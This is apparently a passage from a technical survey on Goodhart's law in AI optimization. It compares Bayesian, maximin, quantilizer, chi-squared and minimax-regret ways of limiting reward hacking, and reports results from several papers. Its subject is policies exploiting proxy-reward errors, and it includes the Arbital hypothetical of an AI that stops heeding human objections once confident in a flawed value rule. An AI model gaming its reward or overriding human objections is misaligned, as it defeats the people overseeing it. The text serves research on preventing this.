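In one case, the true values are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Each action's error is normal with mean zero and its own standard deviation, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 0.3. The agent sees an action's score but not how noisy that score is. An action that scores near 0.5 then has an expected true value of about 0.3, while one that scores 3 has an expected true value of only about 0.13. An action can score 3 only with an error of at least 2.5, which is very unlikely unless its score is extremely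 noisy, and a very noisy score carries little information about true value. A score near 0.5 may well be a precise measurement of a good action. The best choice is therefore an action with a moderate score, even if much higher scores are available.

In another case, which the team called "Goodhart's rollercoaster", the true values have the same range as before, but the errors cluster tightly around −1, 0 and 1. A score of 0.4 most likely means a true value of 0.4 and almost no error. A score of 0.6 is too high to occur with almost no error, so it most likely means a true value of −0.4 and an error of 1. At a score of 1.4, the expected true value is high again. A cap on the proxy score would work badly here because good and bad scores alternate. The posterior mean works well, but only because the agent knows where the clusters are.

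### Demski's objections

The correction assumes that the developer's probabilities are right. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, argues that the correction's success depends mostly on this assumption. He also withdraws his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart. He starts by noting that averaging several imperfect objectives produces another imperfect objective. The average may withstand more optimization than any one of them, but he sees no reason why it should withstand an unlimited amount.

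One requirement is realizability, which means that the prior includes the truth among its hypotheses. Many guarantees for Bayesian learning depend on it, and Demski doubts that it holds for human preferences. When it fails, the prior is misspecified, and the chosen pressure can do harm. A developer who gives even odds to c being 0.05 or 0.25 would choose a pressure of 3.33, and would lose 3.33 if c were really 0.6.

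Demski also asks for calibration, meaning that no systematic adjustment up or down should improve the forecasts. When the developer forecasts a gain of 2, for example, the gain should average 2. Bayesian forecasts have this property if the prior is correct, but otherwise they can stay biased even as evidence accumulates. Methods that correct forecasts against past results can fix recurring errors. They help much less with extremal Goodhart, because there are few past results for rare, extreme outputs.

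Even if the true objective is on the list, optimization may sacrifice it to satisfy the others. Let w be the probability of the true objective, and suppose that every objective on the list ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose also that one plan scores 1 on the true objective and 0 on all the others, and a second plan does the reverse. Their probability-weighted averages are w and 1 − w, so the second plan has the higher average if w is below one half. Giving the true objective a small probability therefore does not guarantee it even a small share of the benefits. Similarly, in the running example with a 10 percent chance of severe error, the developer accepts a loss of 5.61 in that state to gain more in the other.

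If the probabilities are correct, this sacrifice is a reasonable gamble, and Demski accepts that the best policy is then to maximize the average. He objects to what developers commonly do when they can't state correct probabilities, which is to use a broad prior that gives every plausible objective some weight. A broad prior is safer than an overconfident one, but it may still give some objectives too little weight.

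### Armstrong's replies

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, defends the Bayesian approach in several essays and in a reply to Demski. He agrees that it needs realizability. He mainly argues that most examples of Bayesian failure leave out something the developer knows, and that the results improve once the prior or the objective includes it.

For example, people usually know that too much optimization does harm. Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* (2019) starts with an agent that knows only the proxy and considers any error as likely as its exact opposite. The errors cancel in the average, so the agent maximizes the proxy. Armstrong then adds one fact, that maximizing the proxy leads to a worse true result than some default policy. This can be true only if moving from the default policy to the maximizing one raises the average error by more than it raises the average proxy score.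 That rules out many possible errors but not their opposites, so the errors no longer cancel and the agent generally does something other than maximize the proxy.

The running example has the same structure. A developer who considered c = 0.15 and c = −0.15 equally likely would have an E[c] of zero and would never stop optimizing. The developer has a best pressure to stop at because they know that c is positive. But a commenter on the essay pointed out that Armstrong's fact concerns only one policy. Unless the agent also knows that similar policies have similar errors, it can switch to another policy with nearly the same proxy score. Armstrong acknowledges that the agent needs more information to find a good objective.

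He replies that the one-half argument relies on an objective with roughly constant returns. If people lose a great deal when any one important thing disappears, maximizing the average discourages plans that sacrifice one. Armstrong's *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) gives an example in which an agent divides 1,000 units of resources among 1,005 variables, and a variable that receives x units reaches a level of √x. People care about five known variables and 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which 100.

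If the objective includes only the five known variables, the agent gives each of them 200 units and ignores everything else. If the objective is the average over all 105 variables that people care about, each unknown variable counts for a tenth as much as a known one. The agent then spends about two thirds of the resources on the unknown variables, although each gets only about 0.7 units.

Armstrong then makes 40 of the unknown variables 40 times as hard to raise. An agent that maximizes the average nearly ignores these, even though there is about a 98 percent chance that people care about at least one. So he changes the objective to the lowest level among the 105 variables people care about, to reflect the idea that losing any one of them is a disaster. The agent now raises all 1,005 variables to roughly the same level, about 0.6. It is still maximizing an expected value, and its caution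 comes from the new objective.

Armstrong's *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) extends this into an argument against replacing an average with a worst-case rule. A developer who has good reason to think a worst-case rule would avoid some problem can estimate how bad the problem is and include it in the average. The problem is then weighed against other gains, which a worst-case rule does not do. One commenter's counterexample is an opponent who places landmines on the routes a vehicle is most likely to take. The probabilities then depend on the driver's own strategy, and the best response may be to choose a route at random. Demski makes the same point about adversarial Goodhart.

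Armstrong's examples show that maximizing an average need not lead to extreme behaviour. But they give the agent a complete list of variables and the right form for the objective, and he accepted that a missing variable brings the problem back. For realizability, he proposed defining human preferences as the output of a specified process, so that the correct answer is in the hypothesis space by construction. Demski replied that it would be more robust to plan for the case where no hypothesis is right, partly because people may not have an exact set of preferences. He saw some hope in that plausible objectives fit the same data and so should often agree, which makes it harder to satisfy most of them while ruining one. They eventually agreed that adding known facts reduces the problem, but Demski remained unsure whether it could remove the problem completely.

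### An estimated posterior is another proxy

In practice, a developer has to estimate the posterior, and the estimate will have errors. Choosing the option with the highest estimated posterior mean favors options whose means are overestimated, just as maximizing the original proxy favors options whose scores are too high. The *AISC team report* calls this a second-level Goodhart's law. The developer could put a probability distribution on the errors in the posterior, but that distribution would also be an estimate. The team doubts that adding more levels helps, because the first should already include everything the developer knows.

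Arbital describes how this could affect an advanced AI that is uncertain about human values. Its designers define those values by a formal rule about human brains. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it avoids drastic actions and treats people's objections as evidence. Later it learns enough to apply the rule exactly and finds that the rule favours giving everyone heroin. The AI is no longer uncertain about the rule, so it stops treating objections as evidence, but the rule is still wrong. The early caution depended on the AI being uncertain in the cases where the rule was wrong.

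Checking an estimated model on ordinary data may not reveal such errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates a program that assigns refugees to cities to raise employment. In the simulation, no assignment can do better than a random one. The paper applies a published method that fits a model of employment to past data, then uses the model both to choose assignments and to predict their benefit. The method predicts a gain of about 60 percent, although the true gain is zero.

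Bastani and colleagues also proved that large false gains can appear even when the model is accurate and well calibrated on past data and the analyst uses separate data for choosing and evaluating. Separate data removes the effect of random noise but not of systematic bias. For example, statistical methods often pull predictions toward zero where data are scarce, which matters little for typical past decisions but can matter a lot for the decisions that optimization selects. For a reward model, this suggests that good calibration on the reference policy's outputs is weak evidence of good calibration on heavily optimized ones.

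Still, a rough posterior can be much better than none. Suppose a developer believes the chance of severe error is 10 percent and chooses a pressure of 7.14, but half of such proxies actually have severe error. The developer then loses 0.51 on average. A developer who assumed the error was mild and chose 10 would lose 5 on average. The opposite mistake does less harm in this example. A developer who believes the odds are even when the true chance is 10 percent gains 2.56 on average, while the best choice of pressure would gain 3.57.

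Doubts about the prior also give the developer a reason to cap the pressure. If the chance of severe error is 10 percent, a cap of 4 lowers the average gain from 3.57 to 2.88. If it is 50 percent, the same cap turns an average loss of 0.51 into a gain of 1.6.

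## Maximizing the worst-case value

A developer with no sound basis for a prior can still use the maximin rule, which picks the option with the highest worst-case payoff. The rule requires only a list of possible states. Abraham Wald brought this approach into statistics in the 1940s.

In the running example, every pressure above zero yields a smaller gain under severe error than under mild error, so the maximin choice is the best pressure for severe error. That pressure is 2, and it guarantees a gain of 1. If the error turns out to be mild, the developer gains 1.8 instead of the 5 available at a pressure of 10.

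The maximin developer acts like a Bayesian who is certain that the error is severe, so evidence about which error is more likely doesn't change the developer's choice unless it rules out severe error completely. If 99 percent of proxies have mild error, the maximin pressure of 2 gains 1.79 on average, while the Bayesian choice of 9.62 gains 4.81.

However, the maximin choice depends heavily on which values of c are on the list. The maximin pressure is 1/(2c) for the largest c listed, so adding c = 10 cuts the pressure from 2 to 0.05 and the guaranteed gain from 1 to 0.025. Giving c = 10 a 1 percent chance lowered the Bayesian choice only from 3.33 to about 2.

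### Why the list needs limits

Suppose the developer's list of possible true objectives includes every one that scores outputs between 0 and 1. Any policy other than the reference policy makes some outputs more likely. One objective on the list gives those outputs 0 and all others 1, so the new policy does worse than the reference policy under that objective. Only the reference policy avoids a loss under every objective, so a developer using maximin would keep it and not optimize.

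This argument is the same whether the proxy is excellent or useless. To justify any optimization, the developer has to assume something about the errors, and that assumption determines how hard they can optimize under maximin.

One option is to take the worst case over a short list of learned rewards. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, split the preference data into separate parts and train one model on each. Each model implies a score for an answer, based on how much more likely the model makes that answer than the reference policy does. Their method uses the lowest of these scores, so an answer does well only if all the models favour it. They report that this improves on standard direct preference optimization for models of 7 to 34 billion parameters.

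Taking the lowest score for each answer is more cautious than assuming that one of the models is right. Suppose one model gives answer A a score of 1 and answer B a score of 0, a second model does the reverse, and both give a bland answer C a score of 0.4. The lowest scores are 0, 0 and 0.4, so this method favours C. But if one of the models is right, choosing between A and B with equal probability gains 0.5 on average, whichever model it is. Neither approach helps with errors that all the models share, such as those caused by a preference for long answers found throughout the data.

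### A limit on average harm

Taylor's quantilizers rely on an assumption about ordinary behaviour. Suppose the developer trusts the reference policy enough to say that the average harm from its outputs is at most h. Harm is never negative here, so good outputs can't offset bad ones. Since a quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as before, the average harm can grow by at most that factor:

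expected harm ≤ h/q.

With h = 0.01 and q = 0.05, the limit is 0.2. The expected harm reaches this limit if all the harm lies in the top 5 percent, as it might if the highest scores come from outputs that exploit the proxy. The developer doesn't need to know which outputs are harmful or why.

No policy with the same guarantee has a higher average proxy score than the quantilizer. All of the harm might lie in a single output, so a policy can guarantee the limit only if it makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Within that cap, a policy gets the highest average proxy score by making the top-scoring outputs as likely as the cap allows, as the quantilizer does. Best-of-20 has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.05, but if proxy scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average score is 1.87, compared with 2.06 for the quantilizer.

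The developer can also use maximin to choose q. Suppose the true value is the proxy score minus the harm, with the same normal scores and h = 0.01.

| Share kept (q) | Average proxy score | Largest expected harm | Worst-case true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 0.2 | 1.86 |
| 3% | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

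The best share is about 3 percent. If h were 0.1, the best share would be about 18 percent, and the guaranteed value would fall to 0.9.

It is hard to be confident about h because rare disasters can account for most of it. An output that occurs once in a million samples and does 10,000 units of harm adds 0.01 to h, and the developer would probably never see it in testing. The guarantee also weakens over several steps. An agent that makes three successive choices, each from the top 5 percent, can make a particular sequence 8,000 times as likely as it would be without that selection. If some harm requires all three steps, the developer has to apply the limit to whole sequences.

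### A limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues made an early attempt to derive a stopping point from a worst-case assumption. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counted less. Multiplying each frequency by the corresponding reward and adding the results gives the policy's total reward, so both the policy and the reward function can be treated as vectors.

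Karwowski and colleagues remove the parts of the proxy and true reward vectors that cannot affect how policies compare, then take the angle between the two vectors. If the angle is zero, the proxy and the true reward rank all policies the same way. The developer assumes that the angle is at most θ.

Training moves the policy's frequencies in some direction at each step. If that direction is at an angle φ to the proxy, the proxy reward gained per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ. The true reward could be at an angle of φ + θ to the same step, in which case it falls once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. The developer should therefore stop when

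proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × length of the proxy vector.

For example, if θ is 30 degrees, training should stop when a step gains less than half as much per unit of distance as a step straight toward the proxy would.

Training eventually reaches such steps because frequencies can't go below zero. Each time a frequency reaches zero, training has to turn further from the proxy's direction. Karwowski and colleagues proved that if the gain per unit of distance only falls during training, this stopping point has the highest worst-case reward of all the policies that training passes through.

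They also bounded how much reward stopping can cost. If both reward vectors have length 1, the shortfall from the best policy is at most

D − x·cos θ,

where D is the largest distance between any two policies and x is the distance that training has covered. This is a weak guarantee when training stops early, because x is then small.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grids, random environments and decision trees. They made the proxies by mixing the true reward with a second, random reward. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. With the rule, it never fell, but the developer lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment.

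That is a lot to give up when four fifths of the runs had no drop to prevent. The rule stops training as soon as one possible true reward would fall, even if most of the others would still rise. The rule makes more sense when a drop would be very harmful. If the assumed angle θ is larger than necessary, training only stops sooner, but if the true reward lies outside that angle, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

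### A known correlation

An angle that treats every state and action alike is hard to estimate because the developer mostly has data on ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its assumption on ordinary behaviour instead. In one of its examples, a few self-driving cars try to reduce commute times in mixed traffic. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally.

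A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, with r above zero, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy leaves the true reward below that of the reference policy. This excludes scores that were never useful, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, but allows the proxy to be arbitrarily wrong about behaviour that the reference policy rarely or never shows.

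Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, in a small grid world, and in a language model trained on human feedback. In each case, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but optimizing the proxy without a penalty lowered the true reward.

To prevent this, they penalize the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, written χ². Let L be the new probability of an output divided by its probability under the reference policy. Then χ² is the average of (L − 1)² over the reference policy's outputs. It is 0 for an unchanged model and 9 for a model that picks at random from the top tenth. For agents that act over many steps, L compares how often the two policies visit each state and action. Training then maximizes

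average proxy reward − σ·√(1 − r²)·√χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. They proved that this kind of penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. In their experiments, χ² was less sensitive than KL to the weight of the penalty, and it often led to a higher true reward.

### The exact guaranteed gain

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculated the exact worst case over all true rewards with correlation r. To follow the argument, rescale the proxy and the true value so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The true value can then be written as

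true value = r·proxy + √(1 − r²)·U,

where U is the part of the true value that the proxy misses. Under the reference policy, U has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. Otherwise it could be anything.

An average under the new policy is the same as an average under the reference policy with each output weighted by L. These weights have mean 1 and variance χ², and they split in a similar way:

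L = 1 + E[proxy]·proxy + W,

where E[proxy] is the average proxy score under the new policy. W is the part of the change in probabilities that doesn't follow the proxy score in a straight line. Its variance is χ² − E[proxy]².

The average of U under the new policy equals the covariance of U and W. A covariance cannot be larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations, so this average is at least −√(χ² − E[proxy]²). The guaranteed gain is therefore

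r·E[proxy] − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − E[proxy]²).

In the worst case, U is exactly opposed to W, so people dislike precisely the outputs whose probability rose more than their proxy scores explain.

Suppose r = 0.6 and E[proxy] = 1. A policy with a χ² of 1.25 has a guaranteed gain of 0.6 − 0.8·0.5 = 0.2. For a policy with a χ² of 2, it is 0.6 − 0.8·1 = −0.2. Both policies have the same average proxy score, but the second is further from the reference policy. The guaranteed gain is zero when χ² is about 1.56.

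For best-of-n, χ² equals n²/(2n − 1) − 1 if ties are rare. The table shows the guaranteed gain when proxy scores are normally distributed.

| n | E[proxy] | χ² | Guaranteed gain, r = 0.6 | Guaranteed gain, r = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 3.27 | −0.04 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.26 | −0.57 | 0.70 |
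| 64 | 2.34 | 31.3 | −2.65 | −0.10 |

The maximin choice applies very little optimization pressure here. It is n = 3 with a correlation of 0.6 and n = 8 with a correlation of 0.9. If the true value and the error were jointly normal, best-of-64 would gain 1.41 with a correlation of 0.6. The guaranteed gain is much lower because a correlation barely constrains the error in the top 2 percent of outputs, where it could be far larger than elsewhere.

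Other policies can guarantee slightly more than best-of-n. For a given average proxy score, χ² is smallest when L is zero below some cutoff score and rises linearly above it. The best policy of this kind guarantees 0.31 with r = 0.6, compared with 0.28 for best-of-3.

The exact formula also shows that Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty is too weak when r is low. Relative to the proxy reward, the exact penalty has a weight of √(1 − r²)/r, which is 3.2 for r = 0.3, while theirs has a weight of 0.95. For r = 0.9, the weights are close, at 0.48 and 0.44. However, the exact formula subtracts E[proxy]² from χ², so it doesn't penalize the part of the change that follows the proxy.

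### Results in five environments

Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximize this guaranteed gain in nearly the same five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues used. In the language-model task, a 70-million-parameter model supplied the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter model supplied the true reward. The table compares their max-min method with the earlier penalty. All values are relative to the reference policy, which scores zero.

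| Environment | True return, earlier penalty | True return, max-min | Worst case, earlier penalty | Worst case, max-min |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato watering | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max-min had a better worst case in every environment, often by a huge margin. The earlier penalty had a higher true return in traffic, tomato watering and the language model. That comparison somewhat favours the earlier penalty, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose its strength using the true reward, which a real developer can't observe.

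All the worst cases are negative, though. An unchanged policy has E[proxy] = 0 and χ² = 0, so its guaranteed gain is zero, which makes it better than any of these trained policies by the maximin criterion. Training made the worst case much less bad but did not find the maximin policy. One likely reason is that the formula depends on the ratio L, which a neural network had to estimate from samples of the two policies' behaviour.

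The results also varied greatly with the assumed r. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. In traffic, the max-min policy had a higher true return than the reference policy for r = 0.3 and 0.4, but a lower one for the other seven values. In the pandemic simulation, it beat the reference policy only for the three highest values. An exact solution for a very low r would stay close to the reference policy, so the poor results at r = 0.1 probably come from the training rather than the rule.

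A narrower ambiguity set worked better where the developer could justify one. In a second version of the method, Liu and colleagues assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. In traffic, the features were speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. Policies trained this way had positive worst-case values within the narrower set, 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. Their true returns were 16.5 and 3.7, both higher than with the general max-min method.

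However, the true rewards in these two environments used features that the proxies lacked, namely commute time and the political cost of restrictions. A guarantee for weighted sums of known features doesn't cover missing ones. When Liu and colleagues computed the worst case using the true reward's features, it fell to −0.12 in traffic and −0.17 in the pandemic.

### Behaviour the reference policy never shows

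A correlation under the reference policy does not limit how low the true value can be for outputs that the reference policy never produces. χ² is infinite for any policy that produces such outputs, so Liu and colleagues' guarantee covers only policies whose outputs the reference policy could also produce.

In traffic, the policy trained with the earlier penalty spent about 0.04 percent of its time in situations that the reference policy had not visited, while the max-min policy spent none. The worst cases in the table exclude these situations because the formula can't assign them a value.

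In the tomato-watering task, the earlier policy spent 0.025 percent of its time in unvisited situations, and the max-min policy spent 0.001 percent. If the true reward in those situations could be as low as −10,000, the earlier policy's worst case would fall from −1.5 to about −4.0, and the max-min policy's would fall from −1.4 to about −1.5.

Detecting such behaviour is difficult. Liu and colleagues found none in the pandemic and glucose simulations, but they warn that the network estimating L may have missed rare events. In the traffic and tomato-watering simulations, they found that policies trained under the earlier penalty spent less time in unvisited situations when this network was trained for longer. A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible text some probability, so χ² is finite in principle, but the developer still has no data on the rarest texts.

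### What a penalty assumes about the error

The guaranteed gain is a proxy reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy. Many other penalties correspond to a worst case over some ambiguity set. The penalty for a given policy is the largest average error that the set allows under that policy. Liu and colleagues cite several proofs of this equivalence in reinforcement learning.

The table shows what different assumptions about the error (proxy score minus true value) under the reference policy imply.

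| Assumption under the reference policy | Largest average error under the new policy |
| --- | --- |
| Never negative, with an average of at most h | h × largest value of L |
| Average of zero and standard deviation of at most s | s·√χ² |
| Average of exp(error/λ) is at most K | λ·KL + λ·log K |

The first row is the quantilizer's assumption, and the second leads to the kind of penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues use. The last row gives the standard KL penalty plus a constant that doesn't affect the choice of policy. So a developer who uses a KL penalty with weight λ is already maximizing a worst-case value.

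The KL row assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. The error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ violates this assumption for every λ and K, because the average of exp(error/λ) is infinite. A policy can therefore exploit huge errors even when its KL divergence is small. The same error has a standard deviation of only 0.87, so the chi-squared penalty covers it once the developer subtracts the error's average.

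A developer can therefore choose a penalty by asking which errors are plausible. The weight can also be interpreted, because s is a standard deviation that the developer could try to measure on the reference policy's outputs. But a larger set of errors always means a larger penalty, and if the additional errors never occur, the developer gives up true value without any benefit.

### Why best-of-n fails with many samples

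*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to choosing among sampled answers. It assumes that the reward model's squared error, averaged over the reference policy's answers, is at most ε². The average error after selection can then be as large as ε·√(1 + χ²). For best-of-n, 1 + χ² is about n/2, so the possible loss grows roughly as √n.

Such a loss can occur even when ε is only 0.01. Suppose, for example, that the reward model overrates one answer in 10,000 by 1 point, which puts it at the top of the ranking, and scores the rest exactly right. A best-of-100 sample includes one of these overrated answers about 1 percent of the time, and a best-of-10,000 sample about 63 percent.

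Too few samples are also a problem, because the good answers may not be among them. Let C measure how rare good answers are. For a policy that picks at random from the best tenth of answers, C is 10. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n falls short of a good policy by at most about

C/n + √(n·ε²).

The first term falls as n increases and the second rises. At the best n, the shortfall is about (C·ε²)^(1/3). They also proved that, in general, best-of-n can't achieve a better dependence on ε, and that no method can guarantee a shortfall much below √(C·ε²). With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, these expressions equal about 0.12 and 0.04, so best-of-n may leave considerable room for improvement even with the ideal n.

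The underlying difficulty is that n controls two things at once. It determines how thoroughly the developer searches for good answers and also how strongly the developer selects for errors. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a chi-squared penalty of weight β. The best policy under this penalty gives each answer the weight

L = max(0, (score − cutoff)/β),

which is the straight-line shape that also maximizes the guaranteed gain under a known correlation. The cutoff is whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one.

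To sample from this policy, the method first draws n answers from the reference policy and uses their scores to estimate the cutoff. It then goes through the answers, accepting each with probability proportional to L, and outputs the first one it accepts. A larger n approximates the intended policy more closely but doesn't increase the optimization pressure, which depends only on β.

With the right β, the shortfall is about √(C·ε²), which is the best possible up to constants. For any fixed β, the guarantee still holds as n grows. Performance can decline with n if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it can't fall below that level. But the right β depends on C and ε, and the developer may know neither.

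Huang and colleagues cite a proof that a KL penalty can fail to reach the same guarantee, whatever its weight. It also allows much larger changes in probability. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the chi-squared policy makes no answer more than about 10 times as likely as before, whereas the KL policy can raise one answer's probability relative to another's by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

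Huang and colleagues compared their chi-squared method with best-of-n (n = 8,192) on school mathematics problems, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to the unoptimized model, while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9 percent. With the two strongest reward models, both methods raised accuracy by 12 to 13 percent, and best-of-n did very slightly better.

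Across three sets of problems and four reward models, the chi-squared method had the higher average accuracy in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues also picked the best β for their method while keeping n fixed at 8,192, so a smaller n might have reduced the difference. They suggest that right-or-wrong answers favour best-of-n, because their theory predicts that it is close to optimal there when n is well chosen. The chi-squared method's clearest benefit in these tests was protection against a weak reward model when the developer draws far too many samples.

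## Minimizing the largest regret

Maximin protects the developer against severe error even when this gives up most of the possible gain. In the running example, it gives up 3.2 if the error is mild. The minimax regret rule takes that missed gain into account. An option's regret in a given state is its shortfall from the best option for that state, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Like maximin, it needs a list of possible states but no probabilities.

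### Savage's complaint about maximin

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule in 1951 as an alternative to Wald's maximin. In a passage Manski quotes, Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" because it can make people act as if they knew nothing, no matter how much relevant evidence they have.

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) illustrates this with a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it costs 1. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. Under maximin, the owner replaces it, since that never loses more than 1. Suppose the owner also has a free test that is right 99 percent of the time. If the ladder is defective, an owner who relies on the test loses 0.99·1 + 0.01·10 = 1.09 on average, which is more than the 1 lost by always replacing it. So under maximin the owner still replaces the ladder, even if it passes the test.

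The minimax regret rule uses the test. Replacing a sound ladder has a regret of 2, and using a defective one has a regret of 9. Relying on the test lowers the average regret to 0.02 if the ladder is sound and 0.09 if it is defective.

In the running example, suppose a test can tell mild from severe error 99 percent of the time. A maximin developer will choose a pressure of 2 whatever the result. A developer who chooses 10 after a "mild" result and 2 after a "severe" one has an average regret of at most 0.16, compared with 3.2 for always choosing 2.

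Savage called the shortfall "loss" because he found "regret" too "charged with emotion". He pointed out that the two rules agree when the best available payoff is the same in every state, a condition Wald had regarded as typical. In the running example, the best gains are 5 and 1, so the rules disagree.

### The answer to the running example

The best gain for a given c is 1/(4c), so the regret at pressure d is

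1/(4c) − (d − c·d²) = c·(d − 1/(2c))².

| Pressure d | Regret if mild | Regret if severe | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 4.47 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

Between 2 and 10, more pressure lowers the regret under mild error and raises it under severe error. The largest regret is therefore smallest where the two are equal:

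0.05·(10 − d)² = 0.25·(d − 2)².

The largest regret is smallest at d = √(10·2) = 4.47, the geometric mean of the two best pressures, where it is 1.53. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) suggests thinking of the largest regret as the most a decision maker might have to pay to compensate people for a wrong decision.

If the list contains more than two values of c, only the smallest and largest matter, because the regret at any pressure is highest at one end of the range. Adding c = 10 to the list lowers the chosen pressure from 4.47 to 0.71. This is a large drop, but proportionally smaller than the drop from 2 to 0.05 under maximin.

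The main drawback of choosing 4.47 is that the gain under severe error is −0.53, so the developer may end up with a worse model than the reference policy. The rule allows this because it treats a missed improvement and a loss of the same size as equally bad. A developer who disagrees can add the requirement that no state on the list leads to a loss. In the example, this caps the pressure at 4, where the gain under severe error is zero. The largest regret falls as the pressure rises to 4, so the developer chooses 4. The gain under mild error is then 3.2, and the largest regret is 1.8 instead of 1.53.

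### The prior behind the choice

A Bayesian developer would also choose 4.47 if the average of c were 1/(2·4.47) = 0.112, which means a 31 percent chance of severe error. Statisticians call a prior with this chance the least favourable prior, because the lowest average regret the developer can achieve is highest under it. That regret is 1.03 with a 10 percent chance of severe error, 1.53 with 31 percent and 1.33 with 50 percent.

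*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) describes this as a game in which an opponent picks the probabilities of the states to maximize the decision maker's regret. In equilibrium, the minimax regret choice is the best response to the opponent's probabilities. The same argument works for maximin, where the opponent tries to minimize the payoff. In the running example, that opponent would make severe error certain.

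The least favourable prior therefore depends on the rule and the available options, and it need not resemble anyone's beliefs. If only 1 percent of proxies have severe error, a developer using minimax regret still chooses 4.47 and gains 3.43 on average. This is much better than the 1.79 from maximin but well below the Bayesian's 4.81.

Savage gives a simple example of what ignoring such knowledge can lead to. In the 1950s, someone offers an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Accepting and refusing have the same largest regret, so the rule recommends flipping a coin, even though betting against obsolescence was clearly a good investment.

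Another of his examples, which he attributes to Herman Rubin, is about estimating a coin's chance of heads from many tosses, with squared error as the regret. The minimax regret estimate is slightly closer to one half than the observed fraction of heads. With 100,000 tosses, its average squared error is about 0.6 percent smaller than the observed fraction's if the coin is fair, but 55 percent larger if the true chance is 0.8. Minimizing the largest regret therefore improves the worst case slightly but makes errors much larger over most of the range. Savage concluded that the minimax regret rule is at best a rule of thumb, and by 1971 he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" methods of statistics.

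### Regret when there are data

The rule does better at choosing between two treatments after an experiment. If equal numbers of people receive each treatment, it picks the one with the better average result. Manski compares this with a standard significance test, which keeps the old treatment unless the evidence for the new one is strong. With 145 people per treatment and success or failure as the outcome, the largest regret is 0.01 for picking the better average and 0.05 for the test. The test does worse because it limits the chance of one kind of error to 5 percent, regardless of how much harm each kind of error does.

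But minimax regret can also go against strong evidence. Lim and Park discuss an example from the economist Jörg Stoye in which coin flips assign 1,100 people to treatment A or B. By chance, 1,000 get A and 100 get B. A succeeds in 550 cases, or 55 percent, and B in 99 cases, or 99 percent. For this design, the minimax regret rule picks the treatment with the larger surplus of successes over failures, which is A, by 100 to 98.

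Lim and Park proved that every least favourable prior here assumes a difference of about 2.3 percentage points between the treatments' success rates, although the data suggest 44. Small differences are the worst case before the experiment because they are hard to detect but still matter. The rule is designed for that case and doesn't change when the data suggest a larger difference. Fair coin flips would almost never produce such an uneven split, so a bad decision after one adds almost nothing to the rule's average regret. However, in Lim and Park's simulations with 1,000 people, the rule sometimes rejected a treatment that a significance test favoured, particularly when success rates were close to 0 or 100 percent.

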